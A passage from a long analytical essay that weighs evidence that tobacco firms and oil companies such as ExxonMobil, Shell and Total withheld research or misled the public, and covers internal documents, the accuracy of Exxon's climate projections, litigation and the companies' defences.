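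The constituents that rose included arsenic, cadmium, lead, formaldehyde and hydrogen cyanide. Philip Morris's scientists defended their method by arguing that the animal tests also used equal amounts of particles, and that consumers choose cigarettes by tar and taste. But smokers mostly smoke for nicotine, as the industry's own work on compensation had shown. The timing also weakens their defence. In January 1998, the plan was to report results per cigarette. The next month, an INBIFO scientist told Philip Morris that prototypes with additives gave off 10 per cent more particles and 20 per cent more acrolein, a lung irritant, and that the acrolein increase was not relevant after adjusting for the increase in particles. In October, the laboratory changed the plan at the company's request.

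The published charts also left out 19 of the 51 constituents that the laboratory had measured, and the papers didn't report the ammonia results at all. Ammonia makes smoke less acidic and nicotine easier to absorb. According to internal reports, it rose significantly with two of the three groups of additives and fell with the menthol group. Edward Carmines, who led the project, told colleagues that getting the papers accepted had been "an inside job. We went to a journal whose editor knew us". The editor had sat on the company's scientific advisory board.

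The reanalysis of the animal tests is less convincing. Philip Morris usually had nine rats in each group and reported 26 statistically significant effects. Wertz and colleagues kept the published averages but assumed 50 rats per group, and found 194. Averages from nine rats vary a lot by chance, and treating them as averages from 50 makes every difference about 2.4 times as large relative to its margin of error, including differences due only to chance. The calculation supports the complaint that the study was too small to find much, but it doesn't show how many real effects a larger study would have found.

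Project MIX is only partly a case of withheld research. The company withheld the ammonia results and its reason for changing the analysis, but it published a table of toxins per cigarette that Wertz and colleagues needed for their recalculation. Anyone who read only the charts and the conclusion would still have got the wrong idea.

### Philip Morris Japan, 2012 to 2020

Project MIX began before the 1998 settlements, and the companies have since maintained that they changed. Philip Morris International, which split from the American company in 2008, advertises its research on heated tobacco as transparent. In their 2024 paper *"Keep It a Secret"*, Sophie Braznell and colleagues at the University of Bath tested that claim against 24 leaked documents from the company and its Japanese affiliate, dated 2012 to 2020.

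According to the documents, Philip Morris Japan paid for a smoking cessation study by Kyoto University academics and routed the money through a contract research firm. Braznell and colleagues found no public record of the company's involvement. From 2014 to 2019, Philip Morris Japan also paid a consultancy, FTI-Innovations, three million yen a month (about £20,000) to cultivate influential scientists and promote the company's products and research at academic events. The company hid this work even from some of its own staff.

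The two dozen leaked papers are a narrow sample. They cover one national affiliate, whoever leaked them chose them, and legal discovery has not produced the surrounding files. They concern who paid for research and promotion, and none shows the company suppressing a result as Philip Morris suppressed DeNoble's. They are therefore much stronger evidence of continued hidden sponsorship than of continued withholding of findings.

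## The case that oil companies knew and misled the public

Philip Morris twice stopped Victor DeNoble from publishing a paper, but Exxon let its climate scientists publish. Between 1982 and 2014, employees of Exxon and its successor, ExxonMobil, wrote or co-wrote 72 peer-reviewed papers on global warming. The case against the oil companies therefore depends mostly on the companies contradicting their own scientists. The scientists accepted that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, while the companies' executives and trade bodies spent years telling the public, including in advertisements, that nobody could be sure.

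The best-known people making this case are Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard; Geoffrey Supran, who studies fossil fuel propaganda at the University of Miami; and Benjamin Franta, who founded the Climate Litigation Lab at Oxford. States, cities and counties also make it in court. They argue that the companies understood climate change as well as university and government scientists did, and from the late 1980s deliberately exaggerated the doubts about it to protect their business. Brulle, Franta and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, put this argument to the US Supreme Court in Boulder's case, while noting that no court had yet decided whether Boulder's allegations were true.

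These researchers are involved in the litigation. Supran and Oreskes have given expert help to some of the plaintiffs, and the *Franta Declaration* (2026) is part of the record in a suit that Multnomah County, Oregon, brought against Exxon, Shell, TotalEnergies' American arm, the American Petroleum Institute and others.

### What the industry heard before Exxon's programme

The documents cited in the Center for Climate Integrity's *Climate Fraud 101* go back to 1957, when H. R. Brannon and his colleagues at Humble Oil, which later became part of Exxon, measured how far carbon from coal and oil had mixed into the air and the sea. Fossil carbon is so old that its radioactive carbon-14 has decayed away, so it dilutes the carbon-14 in the atmosphere as it builds up. The Humble scientists published their results.

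Two years later the physicist Edward Teller spoke at a symposium organised for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade body. Supran told the Senate Budget Committee in 2024 that Teller had warned of warming "sufficient to melt the ice cap and submerge New York". In November 1965 President Johnson's science advisers published a report on pollution that discussed carbon dioxide at length. The institute's president, Frank Ikard, promptly described it to the annual meeting, telling members that by 2000 carbon dioxide might have altered the planet's heat balance enough to change the climate.

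The institute then paid the Stanford Research Institute, a contract laboratory, to review what scientists knew about gases that pollute the air. In their 1968 report, Elmer Robinson and R. C. Robbins considered significant temperature changes almost certain by 2000. They said scientists were unsure what long-lived pollutants were doing to the environment, but thought the damage could be severe. They also complained that nobody was working on ways to control carbon dioxide emissions.

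Between 1979 and 1983 the institute and some of the largest American oil companies ran a task force to follow climate research. At a meeting in 1980 John Laurmann, a Stanford researcher, gave its members a rough timetable. He expected 1°C of warming by about 2005, which people would barely notice; 2.5°C by 2038, which would have major economic consequences; and 5°C by 2067, which would have "globally catastrophic effects".

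This is good evidence that the industry's leaders had heard the warning, some of them before most politicians had. But it doesn't show that they knew before the information was public. Teller's speech appeared in a published volume, Ikard was summarising a White House report that anyone could read, and Robinson and Robbins were mostly reviewing other scientists' papers. An executive who had heard all this could not honestly have claimed in 1990 to be unaware of the problem, and Oreskes and her colleagues mainly use the evidence to make that point.

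### Exxon's own research

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon Research and Engineering, briefed the Management Committee, the company's most senior executives. In a written version the next year, he reported that scientists generally agreed that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2 to 3°C on average, he wrote, and by as much as 10°C at the poles. He thought people had five to ten years before they might need to make hard decisions about energy. One of his graphs, which projected a planet hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years, came from a paper that the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell had published four months before the briefing.

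Black was reporting other people's research. In December 1978 his colleague Henry Shaw argued that Exxon needed its own scientific team to judge the evidence and "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation".

Exxon's most ambitious experiment began in August 1979 on the *Esso Atlantic*, a supertanker that sailed between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. Working with Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty observatory, Exxon fitted the ship with instruments that measured carbon dioxide in the air and surface water along the route. The sea absorbs carbon dioxide where the pressure of the gas is lower in the water than in the air above. Enough readings from different places would help scientists estimate how much of people's carbon dioxide emissions the oceans absorb and how much stays in the air to trap heat. Exxon ended the project in 1982 and concentrated on computer models.

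Brian Flannery, an Exxon scientist, built several of these with Martin Hoffert of New York University. They were energy balance models, much simpler than the models climate scientists use today, and they compared the sunlight the planet absorbs with the heat it radiates to space. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the outgoing heat, so the surface warms until the two match again. Flannery and Hoffert added an ocean that slowly stores heat, which delays the warming by decades. In a 1985 company presentation Flannery called this work "state of the art", and he and Hoffert published it the same year in a volume for the US Department of Energy.

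In August 1981 Roger Cohen, who ran theoretical research at Exxon's corporate laboratories, objected to a superior's draft that described the likely effects as "well short of catastrophic". He thought this was too reassuring, because under the company's own planning scenario the later effects might well be catastrophic for a large share of the world's people.

In a status report the next year, Cohen wrote that "a clear scientific consensus has emerged" that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate scientists’ warnings were buried by the industries they once advised* (2026) also quotes his recommendation that Exxon publish its results. He argued that refusing would breach the company's "ethical credo on honesty and integrity". Exxon followed his advice, and its researchers published papers in journals in 1983 and 1984.

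The best-known document of the period is a briefing that Exxon's environmental affairs staff sent to managers in November 1982, marked for authorised company use only. It includes a graph of carbon dioxide and temperature through the twenty-first century, based on the company's own forecasts of energy use. The staff wrote that limiting the warming would require major cuts in fossil fuel use, but they thought it premature to make such changes at once, with so much still uncertain. Many people outside the company held the same view in 1982, and an executive could have concluded from the briefing that there was time to wait.

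### How accurate the projections were

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, published in *Science* in January 2023 by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, was the first systematic test of the company's forecasts. It covered 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and the 72 peer-reviewed papers. Seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003 contained both a projection of future temperature and the greenhouse gas levels behind it. Some included high, central and low scenarios for carbon dioxide, so the twelve documents yielded 16 projections.

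Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the 16 and copied the other four from outside research. They worked with academics on 11 of the 12. Supran and colleagues think Exxon produced only the 1982 graph by itself.

They tested each projection from the year of its document to 2019, or to the projection's last year if that was earlier. They fitted one straight line to the projected temperatures and another to the average of five observed temperature records, then compared the slopes. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the slopes included zero, meaning that the gap was small enough to be due to the uncertainties in the two lines.

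This comparison can be unfair to a good climate model. A scientist may understand perfectly how the planet responds to carbon dioxide and still guess wrongly how much coal people will burn. So Supran and colleagues also compared warming with radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre. If carbon dioxide rises from C₀ to C₁, the forcing is:

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C₁ ÷ C₀)

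Supran and colleagues calculated how much warming each projection implied at the time carbon dioxide doubles, and compared it with the observed figure. They divided the projection's warming by its forcing and multiplied by 3.7, the approximate forcing from a doubling. For example, a rise from 340 to 410 parts per million produces a forcing of about 1.0, so a model that warmed by 0.5°C over that period would imply about 1.85°C per doubling.

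The share of accurate projections depends on the comparison used and on whether every scenario counts separately or each graph or table counts as one forecast.

| Comparison | Accurate, out of 16 projections | Accurate, out of 12 graphs and tables |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 (63%) | 10 (83%) |
| Warming for a given forcing | 12 (75%) | 9 (75%) |

This is where the paper's headline range of 63 to 83 per cent comes from.

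The test favours vague forecasts, because wide uncertainty bars are harder to miss. Supran and colleagues therefore also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of a forecast that the temperature would not change at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of the no-change forecast)

The errors are root-mean-square errors, meaning the square root of the average squared error. With a single pair of slopes, the error is the gap between them. If a model projected 0.25°C of warming per decade and the planet warmed by 0.20°C, the model was wrong by 0.05°C and the no-change forecast by 0.20°C, so the score is 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 75 per cent. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and a projection worse than the no-change forecast scores below zero.

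For warming over time, the 16 projections scored an average of 67 per cent, and the 12 from Exxon's own models averaged 72 per cent. The earliest, from Black's briefing, projected far too much warming and scored below zero. The central scenario that Hoffert and Flannery published in 1985 scored 99 per cent. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, plus or minus 0.04°C.

Any projection of some warming, but less than twice what occurred, beats a no-change forecast, so the comparison with outside scientists is more informative. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues scored 18 projections that academic and government scientists had published between 1970 and 2007. The projections had an average skill score of 69 per cent and average warming of 0.19°C per decade, both almost the same as Exxon's. The three scenarios that James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored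 between 38 and 66 per cent. Two of the 18 outside projections were also among Exxon's 16, but removing them made almost no difference.

The famous 1982 graph should be read more cautiously than it usually is. It scored 82 per cent on warming over time but only 37 per cent on warming for a given forcing, with a wide margin of error. Its close match with the temperature record is therefore probably due in part to two errors that cancelled out, one about future forcing and one about how strongly the planet would respond.

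The study shows that Exxon's scientists were about as good at projecting global warming as anyone else, and that the company had their results. It doesn't show that Exxon was ahead. Most of the projections came from collaborations with academics, and five of the twelve documents were in the open literature. Supran and colleagues accept this, and claim that Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists and then worked to deny it. British American Tobacco, by contrast, had a theory of nicotine addiction that the Surgeon General's committee had not seen.

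The internal documents also included more specific predictions. Ten company reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985 estimated when scientists would be able to tell human-caused warming from natural variation. The median estimate was 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC reported a discernible human influence in 1995. Five company studies between 1982 and 2005 estimated how much carbon people could still emit while keeping warming below 2°C or carbon dioxide below 550 parts per million. Converted to emissions between 2015 and 2100, these estimates ranged from 251 to 716 billion tonnes, which includes the modern estimate of 442 to 651 billion.

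### Total and Shell

Most of the detailed evidence concerns Exxon, partly because reporters found more of its papers. Historians have found less about the European companies, but enough to show that Exxon's understanding was not unusual.

In 1971, Total's magazine published an article by the geographer François Durand-Dastès. He expected that if people kept burning coal and oil at the same pace, carbon dioxide would reach 400 parts per million around 2010 and the planet would warm by 1 to 1.5°C, enough to melt part of the ice caps. The concentration passed 400 about five years later than he forecast. Christophe Bonneuil, Pierre-Louis Choquet and Franta found the article and published a history of the company's response in *Global Environmental Change* in 2021. They write that Total and Elf, a French rival it later absorbed, heard about the problem again in the 1980s through an international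 oil industry association in which Exxon took the lead, then helped cast doubt on the science before international negotiations began. The 1971 article was not withheld research, since Total published it.

Shell's main document, a confidential report called *The Greenhouse Effect*, is closer to the tobacco papers. A company working group wrote the report, which is dated May 1988. The group estimated that Shell's oil, gas and coal had accounted for 4 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1984. It feared that by the time anyone could detect the warming, it might be too late to reverse its effects or even stabilise them. The report became public in 2018, after the Dutch journalist Jelmer Mommers obtained it.

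Shell was also more open than Exxon in some ways. In 1989 *The New York Times* reported that Shell was planning a North Sea gas platform a metre or two higher than usual in case the sea rose. In 1991 Shell released a film for schools and universities, *Climate of Concern*, that warned of climate change in terms similar to those of its confidential report. But until 1998 Shell belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby that disputed the science.

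### What the companies told the public

On 3 August 1988, less than two months after Hansen's testimony, Exxon spokesman Joseph Carlson circulated a draft on the greenhouse effect, proposing that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". Ten years later, a team working with the American Petroleum Institute, whose members included Exxon, drafted a communications plan. The team defined victory as getting average citizens to "understand" the uncertainties in climate science, and it proposed recruiting scientists to stress those uncertainties in public.

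A draft doesn't prove what a company did, but Exxon's leaders spoke in much the same way. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said that projections of future climate rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2000 he wrote that scientists could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. In 2005 he told a television interviewer that the data were "not compelling", and brought up sunspots and the Earth's wobble. His successor, Rex Tillerson, told shareholders in 2013 that climate models were "not competent".

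Supran and colleagues compare these remarks with the company's research. In 2015 Tillerson said that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, because the models were not good enough. Exxon's 1982 projection put the difference at 1.3°C. Raymond complained in 1997 that the people now predicting warming had predicted an ice age in the 1970s. But in 1977 Black had given the company's top executives a graph that predicted warming. Only about 14 per cent of the relevant scientific papers published between 1965 and 1977 had anticipated cooling.

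The company's scientists reported an uncertainty of about 21 per cent either way in their projections, compared with 16 per cent in the outside models. That range is wide enough to affect how quickly a government should act, but far too narrow to include no warming at all. Supran and colleagues found no company scientist who suggested that human-caused warming would not happen.

The strength of the charge depends on the date, as it does for the *Frank Statement*. In 1990 the IPCC could not separate the human effect from natural variation, so good scientists agreed with companies that stressed uncertainty then. By 2001 the IPCC considered it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. When ExxonMobil said in 2004 that uncertainties still prevented "objective, quantitative determinations" of the human role, its own scientists had already published several. Raymond may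 simply have disagreed with them, as executives are free to do, but he never mentioned in these statements that they had reached a different conclusion.

As far as Supran and colleagues know, ExxonMobil also didn't tell investors or customers what its carbon calculations meant for its business. If people can burn only a limited amount of carbon, some of the oil and gas that companies count as assets may have to stay in the ground, and investors would want to know that.

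### The study of 187 documents

In 2017, Supran and Oreskes collected 187 climate documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, dated 1977 to 2014. They classified every one to try to avoid relying on a few damaging quotations. The set consisted of 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications and 36 advertorials from *The New York Times*. An advertorial is a paid advertisement laid out like a newspaper opinion piece, and Mobil had been buying them in the *Times* since the 1970s.

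For each document, they asked whether its writers treated climate change as real and human-caused, as serious and as solvable. On the causal question, a document could acknowledge human-caused warming, express doubt about it, do both or take no position. They made allowance for doubt they judged reasonable. They also recorded whether the writers discussed fossil fuel reserves that companies might never be able to use.

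With that allowance, 83 per cent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 per cent of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, and 81 per cent expressed doubt. In a typical one from October 1997, Mobil told readers that climate science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". Documents that were more accessible to the public generally expressed more doubt. Twenty-four documents mentioned unusable reserves, none of them an advertorial.

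ExxonMobil research executive Vijay Swarup published a formal objection in 2020 in *Environmental Research Letters*, the journal that had published the study. He argued that Supran and Oreskes had conflated Exxon and Mobil, which were competitors until they merged in 1999. Most of the advertorials were Mobil's, while most of the internal documents and scientific papers were Exxon's, so the contradiction might be between one company's scientists and another company's advertisers.

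Swarup also relied on Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert in content analysis whose textbook Supran and Oreskes had cited. ExxonMobil had commissioned her to review the study, and she concluded that it was neither reliable nor objective. One of her complaints was that the two researchers had classified the documents themselves. They knew which ones were advertisements and had strong opinions about the company.

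Supran and Oreskes replied that Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil had each misled the public. They pointed to Exxon's publications under Raymond and to the advertorials that ExxonMobil kept buying after the merger. In a follow-up, they examined documents they had not known about in 2017 and reported that these strengthened their original result.

The merger objection is a fair criticism of the headline figures. Readers who learn that 80 per cent of internal documents accepted the science and 12 per cent of advertorials did will assume that the same people were behind both, and for much of the 1990s they were not. The objection does not apply after 1999, when one company employed the scientists and Raymond and bought the advertisements. Even before the merger, Mobil had belonged to the petroleum institute's task force and had described the greenhouse effect to its managers in a 1983 newsletter,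 so its advertisers could have found out what its technical staff thought.

Neuendorf's criticism would matter more if the results were close. Classifiers who disliked the company might have misclassified a borderline advertorial, but they would have had to do this dozens of times to create a gap of about 70 percentage points. ExxonMobil could have tested for this bias by hiring people with no opinion on the subject to classify the same documents, but it has not published any such test.

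### The evidence Massachusetts filed in April 2026

On 15 April 2026 Massachusetts added documents and testimony from discovery to the public record. ExxonMobil had asked the court to limit the state's depositions, and the state filed the material to show that the disputed topics were relevant. The filing got little attention until October, when Inside Climate News covered it in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (2026) and the climate advocates Aaron Regunberg and David Arkush quoted from it in *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (2026).

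The 1992 paper "Climate Change Impacts on Northern Offshore Petroleum Operations" examines what a warmer climate would mean for drilling in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada. The author expected a "much thinner ice sheet" there and wrote that if ice conditions became less severe as predicted, "offshore petroleum operations will become easier and less costly". Regunberg and Arkush ask how many more reports like this the company is "sitting on".

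ExxonMobil did not withhold this work. The Center for Climate Integrity, a critic of the company, lists it as a presentation that Ken Croasdale of Esso Resources, part of Exxon's Canadian affiliate, gave to a Canada–US symposium in 1992. This was almost certainly the meeting held in Whitehorse, Yukon, from 12 to 14 May to discuss climate change with people living in the Arctic. The University of Waterloo sold the proceedings, *Impacts of climate change on resource management in the north*, for 25 Canadian dollars, and they include work on offshore petroleum operations. The *Los Angeles Times* quoted Croasdale's 1992 remarks in its October 2015 investigation.

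The paper is still useful to the state because it shows that Croasdale, an ice engineer, took the warming forecasts seriously enough to work out how they would affect drilling costs, in the same decade that his parent company's chief executive was mocking them. In 1996 Mobil, Shell and Exxon's Canadian affiliate submitted an environmental impact statement for a gas project off Nova Scotia that allowed for half a metre of sea-level rise due to global warming. Brulle and colleagues argue that the companies relied on climate science to protect their own business while questioning it in public. Neither document was secret, so they are evidence that the companies contradicted themselves, but not that they concealed what they knew.

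The other main item is new and concerns fuel made from algae. ExxonMobil spent years advertising its research into this fuel, and according to Regunberg and Arkush, it spent nearly half as much on the advertising as on the research. On 5 August 2025 the state's lawyers questioned Joseph Weissman, a scientist from the programme, under oath. They showed him a statement from a 2018 press release that presented algae fuel as a climate solution the company would soon produce in quantity, and asked whether the statement was misleading. "All the clauses in there are patently false," he answered. "And I told them so." He called the project a "dead end". Somebody had written in an internal memo about the company's aims that consumers should believe ExxonMobil was "committed to helping solve climate change".

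Weissman's last sentence matters most because, if he told the company before it issued the release, it cannot argue that its publicity staff made an innocent mistake. The state would also have a witness in a position close to DeNoble's, that of a company scientist who objected and was overruled. The published extract does not show when he said it, to whom, or what they replied, and other people in the programme may have been more hopeful. The whole transcript would answer some of this. The state chose the extracts to win an argument about discovery.

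Documents that a House committee obtained also cast doubt on the advertising. In one email, Darren Woods, ExxonMobil's chief executive, approved an advertisement that other officials had said might wrongly imply that the algae research was "in scale-up mode", according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Criticized ICN Stories Publicly, But Privately, Didn’t Dispute The Findings*. By March 2023 ExxonMobil and the other large oil companies had all stopped funding algae research.

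More of this evidence may become available in other cases. In May 2026, a District of Columbia judge ordered Exxon to give the District, which is suing it over similar claims, all the documents it had produced in Massachusetts, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The District will therefore not have to gather evidence from scratch, as confidentiality orders once forced each tobacco plaintiff to do.

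### ExxonMobil's answer

In its *Amended Answer* to the Massachusetts suit, ExxonMobil denies every allegation that it does not specifically admit. It has made its broader case in public since 2015. When the first articles appeared, it called their accusations "way off the mark" in a draft reply, though Inside Climate News reports that in private it did not dispute the findings. After further documents came out in 2016, a spokesman, Alan Jeffers, said it was "not a credible thesis" that Exxon had definitive knowledge of human-caused warming before the world's scientists did, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pressure on Exxon Over Climate Change Intensifies With New Documents*. In response to the *Science* study in 2023, the company said that people who talk about what Exxon knew are "wrong in their conclusions". It also argues that it published its research, and points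 out that it won a fraud trial in New York in 2019.

Jeffers was right that Exxon had no private proof, and the documents don't support campaigners who write as though it did. But Oreskes and Supran's argument holds even if Exxon was not first, as long as the company's leaders had good reason to believe something and told the public otherwise.

When Judge Karen Green of the Massachusetts Superior Court refused to dismiss the state's suit against Exxon in June 2021, she ruled that the state could win on its advertising claims by showing that Exxon's statements were misleading, even if they were not literally false. The state therefore doesn't need to show that Exxon knew about climate risks before anyone else. Exxon has also tried to collect evidence that investors and consumers were already aware of those risks, which would let it argue that its statements misled nobody. In July 2024 the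 court limited that effort to documents that the state had disclosed or that were otherwise publicly available, according to the Climate Litigation Database, but it did not yet rule on the argument itself. The argument is awkward for ExxonMobil because its chief executive was telling those same investors and consumers in 2005 that the data were not compelling.

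## The companies' case that nothing important was hidden

The cigarette companies and ExxonMobil have both argued that outside scientists already knew whatever company scientists knew, that the companies published their research, and that critics rely on a few documents out of millions. If a company is right about all of this, it hid nothing important, though it could still have misled the public.

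ExxonMobil made all three arguments in October 2015, about a month after journalists began publishing stories based on its old climate papers. Ken Cohen, its vice president for public affairs, said the company had supported climate science for nearly 40 years and had worked "in an open and transparent way". He accused activists of using "deliberately cherry-picked statements" to suggest that its researchers had reached definite conclusions decades earlier. He said that those researchers knew the science was still developing and that their view "mirrored global understanding". ExxonMobil also pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed papers by its scientists.

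### Peter Rowell's testimony on nicotine

The cigarette companies made their scientific case through expert witnesses. Peter Rowell, a professor of pharmacology at the University of Louisville, had studied nicotine for about thirty years when he testified for them in the trial before Kessler. The companies' lawyers first approached him in 1995. He and a colleague, Lawrence Carr, read more than 1,000 published articles and wrote a history of nicotine research. Rowell then searched the companies' internal papers for anything that outside scientists had not known. He concluded in *Joint Defendants' Written Direct Examination of Peter P. Rowell, Ph.D* that allegations of secret knowledge about nicotine were "untrue".

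His method was sensible, and he finished the history before he saw any internal papers, so he could not have shaped it to fit them. But the companies had paid him about $175,000 by the end of 2004, and their lawyers chose most of the papers he read. These were mainly papers that state attorneys general had picked out as important, which made the selection fairer. He also checked the companies' document website in 1999 and found nothing significant that he had missed.

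Rowell showed that people had been calling smokers addicts long before Addison Yeaman did. In 1942 the *Lancet* published a study in which Lennox Johnston, a British doctor, injected 35 volunteers with nicotine and wrote that smokers regarded tobacco the way addicts regard their drug. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians used "habit" and "addiction" almost interchangeably. The industry had paid for a 1961 review of more than 6,000 references on tobacco, and the Surgeon General's committee relied on it.

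Rowell could also match most of what Battelle measured in Hippo I with earlier publications. Scientists had already reported that nicotine or smoking makes the body retain water, releases a stress hormone, raises fatty acids in the blood and affects body weight. In Hippo II, the comparison with reserpine, Battelle's scientists admitted they had failed to find a biochemical explanation for nicotine's effects on the brain.

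He also offered an innocent reason for keeping the Battelle reports from the committee. In 1963 Sir Charles Ellis sent them to the Tobacco Research Council, the British industry's research body. Two pharmacologists there could not follow some of the experiments and thought the work too incomplete to publish. Ellis advised Brown and Williamson to "wait and hope" that the committee would ask manufacturers for their research, and to hand over the reports if it did.

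A company can reasonably hold back research that its reviewers consider poor, which weakens the charge of withholding. But Ellis left it to the committee to ask for reports it may not have known existed. In 1964 he told Battelle that British American Tobacco had used the general results "repeatedly" to support a positive view of nicotine, so the company trusted the work enough to use it. Rowell did not discuss two Battelle scientists' theory of addiction, which would probably have interested the committee most. Jack Henningfield, an addiction researcher who testified for the government, conceded that the Hippo findings themselves would not have changed the committee's opinion, but he thought the members might have cared that the companies assumed nicotine was critical to smoking.

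Rowell's argument is stronger for the years after 1964. In 1972 the *Consumer Reports* editors published a book with a chapter called "Nicotine as an Addicting Drug". In 1976 the British researcher Michael Russell wrote that "People smoke for nicotine but they die from tar". Critics often quote a paper in which the Philip Morris scientist William Dunn described the cigarette as a dispenser of nicotine, but Dunn wrote it for a conference whose proceedings came out as a book.

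Context also helps the companies explain Lorillard's Nicotine Augmentation Project, whose name sounds like a plan to hook smokers. A 1976 company memorandum lists the reasons for the project as pressure from competitors and recommendations from health agencies. Russell and others had suggested that a cigarette with little tar and a moderate amount of nicotine would do less harm, because smokers could get their usual nicotine with less tar. William Farone, testifying for the government, said he applauded Lorillard for trying.

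Rowell also disputed the common belief that adding ammonia lets smokers absorb more nicotine. He argued that the lungs absorb about 90 per cent of inhaled nicotine whatever the acidity of the smoke, because fluids in the lungs neutralise the smoke. Scientists at British American Tobacco and Reynolds had reached the same conclusion in internal papers. If he is right, ammonia mainly affects how strong a cigarette tastes, and some documents that critics read as plans to increase the dose were about flavour.

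He granted that Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele had improved the method for testing whether rats will work for nicotine, but said that their results only confirmed published findings. The published record supports much of this, and Philip Morris did not prevent scientists from learning that nicotine is rewarding. An Australian group reported rats giving themselves nicotine in 1977. In 1981 *Science* published a study in which monkeys kept pressing a lever for it at high rates. In 1983, the year Philip Morris made DeNoble withdraw his paper, Henningfield and colleagues reported that smokers would give themselves nicotine through a vein.

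DeNoble's improvement still mattered, because other laboratories could have used the method years sooner. *Nicotine maintains robust self-administration in rats on a limited-access schedule* (Corrigall and Coen, 1989) reported a very similar result in *Psychopharmacology*, the journal that had accepted DeNoble's paper six years earlier. The rats had to press five times for each dose. They took the drug reliably, stopped when the experimenters replaced it with salt water, and responded to mecamylamine and hexamethonium much as DeNoble's had.

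Rowell's testimony has two larger gaps. First, he named no earlier study of rats taking nicotine and acetaldehyde together. He argued instead that DeNoble's results on the combination did not show dependence, which may be true but doesn't show that anyone outside Philip Morris knew about the effect. Second, the lawyers did not ask him how smokers compensate for weaker cigarettes, a subject on which the appeal judges later accepted that the companies were ahead. He did cite outside researchers who had studied it since the late 1960s.

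### The definition of addiction

The companies also argued that they had not lied about addiction because nicotine did not fit the accepted definition. In 1957 the World Health Organization defined drug addiction as involving intoxication, an overpowering desire for the drug, a tendency to increase the dose, dependence, and harm to both the user and society. It defined "habituation" as involving a desire but no compulsion, and harm mainly to the user. The Surgeon General's committee copied these definitions word for word in 1964, and since smokers are not intoxicated, it classified smoking as a habituation.

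Two UCSF researchers interviewed a surviving member of the committee, Charles LeMaistre, about how it reached this decision (Mars and Ling 2008). He recalled that the other members considered smoking addictive, but Maurice Seevers, a pharmacologist, convinced them that they had to use the WHO's definitions. Seevers had called the same definitions "beyond salvage" in 1962. He had also been a paid consultant to the American Tobacco Company. He resigned from that role while the committee worked, and a company memorandum records that he wanted to be rehired afterwards.

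Mars and Ling consider this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. The American Cancer Society had nominated Seevers, he had told the Surgeon General's office about the consultancy, and he may simply have deferred to the WHO. But the companies cannot cite the 1964 report as a wholly independent verdict, because one of their consultants helped write that part of it.

The WHO abandoned the distinction later in 1964. In 1988 the Surgeon General used three main criteria for an addictive drug: people use it compulsively, it affects the mind, and its effects reinforce its use. No experiment on rats could have shown that nicotine met the 1957 definition, because nicotine does not intoxicate. But DeNoble had tested for reinforcement, so Philip Morris was holding back relevant evidence while experts were changing the definition.

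Mars and Ling also compared the testimony of eight expert witnesses, four of them scientists who had worked for tobacco companies (Rowell was not in the sample). The company scientists denied that nicotine was addictive, and two of them cited the 1964 definition. Some softened their answers after October 1999, when Philip Morris publicly accepted that smoking was addictive. One of these, Richard Carchman, a former head of research at the company, answered "Nothing" when a lawyer asked him what had changed in the science between 1994 and 2000.

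The companies had a practical reason to care about the word "addiction". In 1980 a Tobacco Institute employee reported a warning from Philip Morris's lawyers that addiction was the most potent weapon a lawyer could use against the companies in a lung cancer case, because they could not call smoking a free choice if the smoker was addicted. Their opponents also chose the word for its effect. Rowell quoted the record of a National Institute on Drug Abuse meeting whose participants preferred "addiction" for "its visceral effect on the public".

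In 1994, James Johnston of Reynolds told Congress that nicotine did not meet the classic definition of addiction because "There is no intoxication". He was right under that definition, but it was thirty years out of date, and most people watching would have taken him to mean that smokers could easily stop.

### The defence that everybody knew

Tobacco companies once told juries that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer, but later told them that the danger was common knowledge. The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* describes this change in Florida, where thousands of smokers had individual claims. If the danger was common knowledge, a smoker who got cancer had knowingly taken the risk. The companies hired historians to establish what ordinary people had known. Rowell argued that the difficulty of quitting was also well known, citing Mark Twain's joke that quitting was easy because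 he had done it a hundred times.

Robert Proctor criticised two of these historians, Kenneth Ludmerer and Peter English, in an article for the History News Network. Ludmerer was an expert on medical education who had never published on tobacco. English wrote that toxicologists first found benzpyrene, a carcinogen, in tobacco smoke in 1954, but the Argentine researcher Angel Roffo had identified it in the 1930s. Proctor had his own reasons to look for errors, but English's error matters because the companies benefit if jurors believe that scientists learned of the danger late and smokers learned of it early.

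The historians were probably right that most Americans had heard that cigarettes might be dangerous. But a few weeks after the mouse tumours were reported in 1953, the manufacturers paid to publish the *Frank Statement* so that smokers would doubt what they had heard. The companies also had evidence that the public did not know about addiction, including the Brown and Williamson employee's 1978 remark that very few consumers knew about it.

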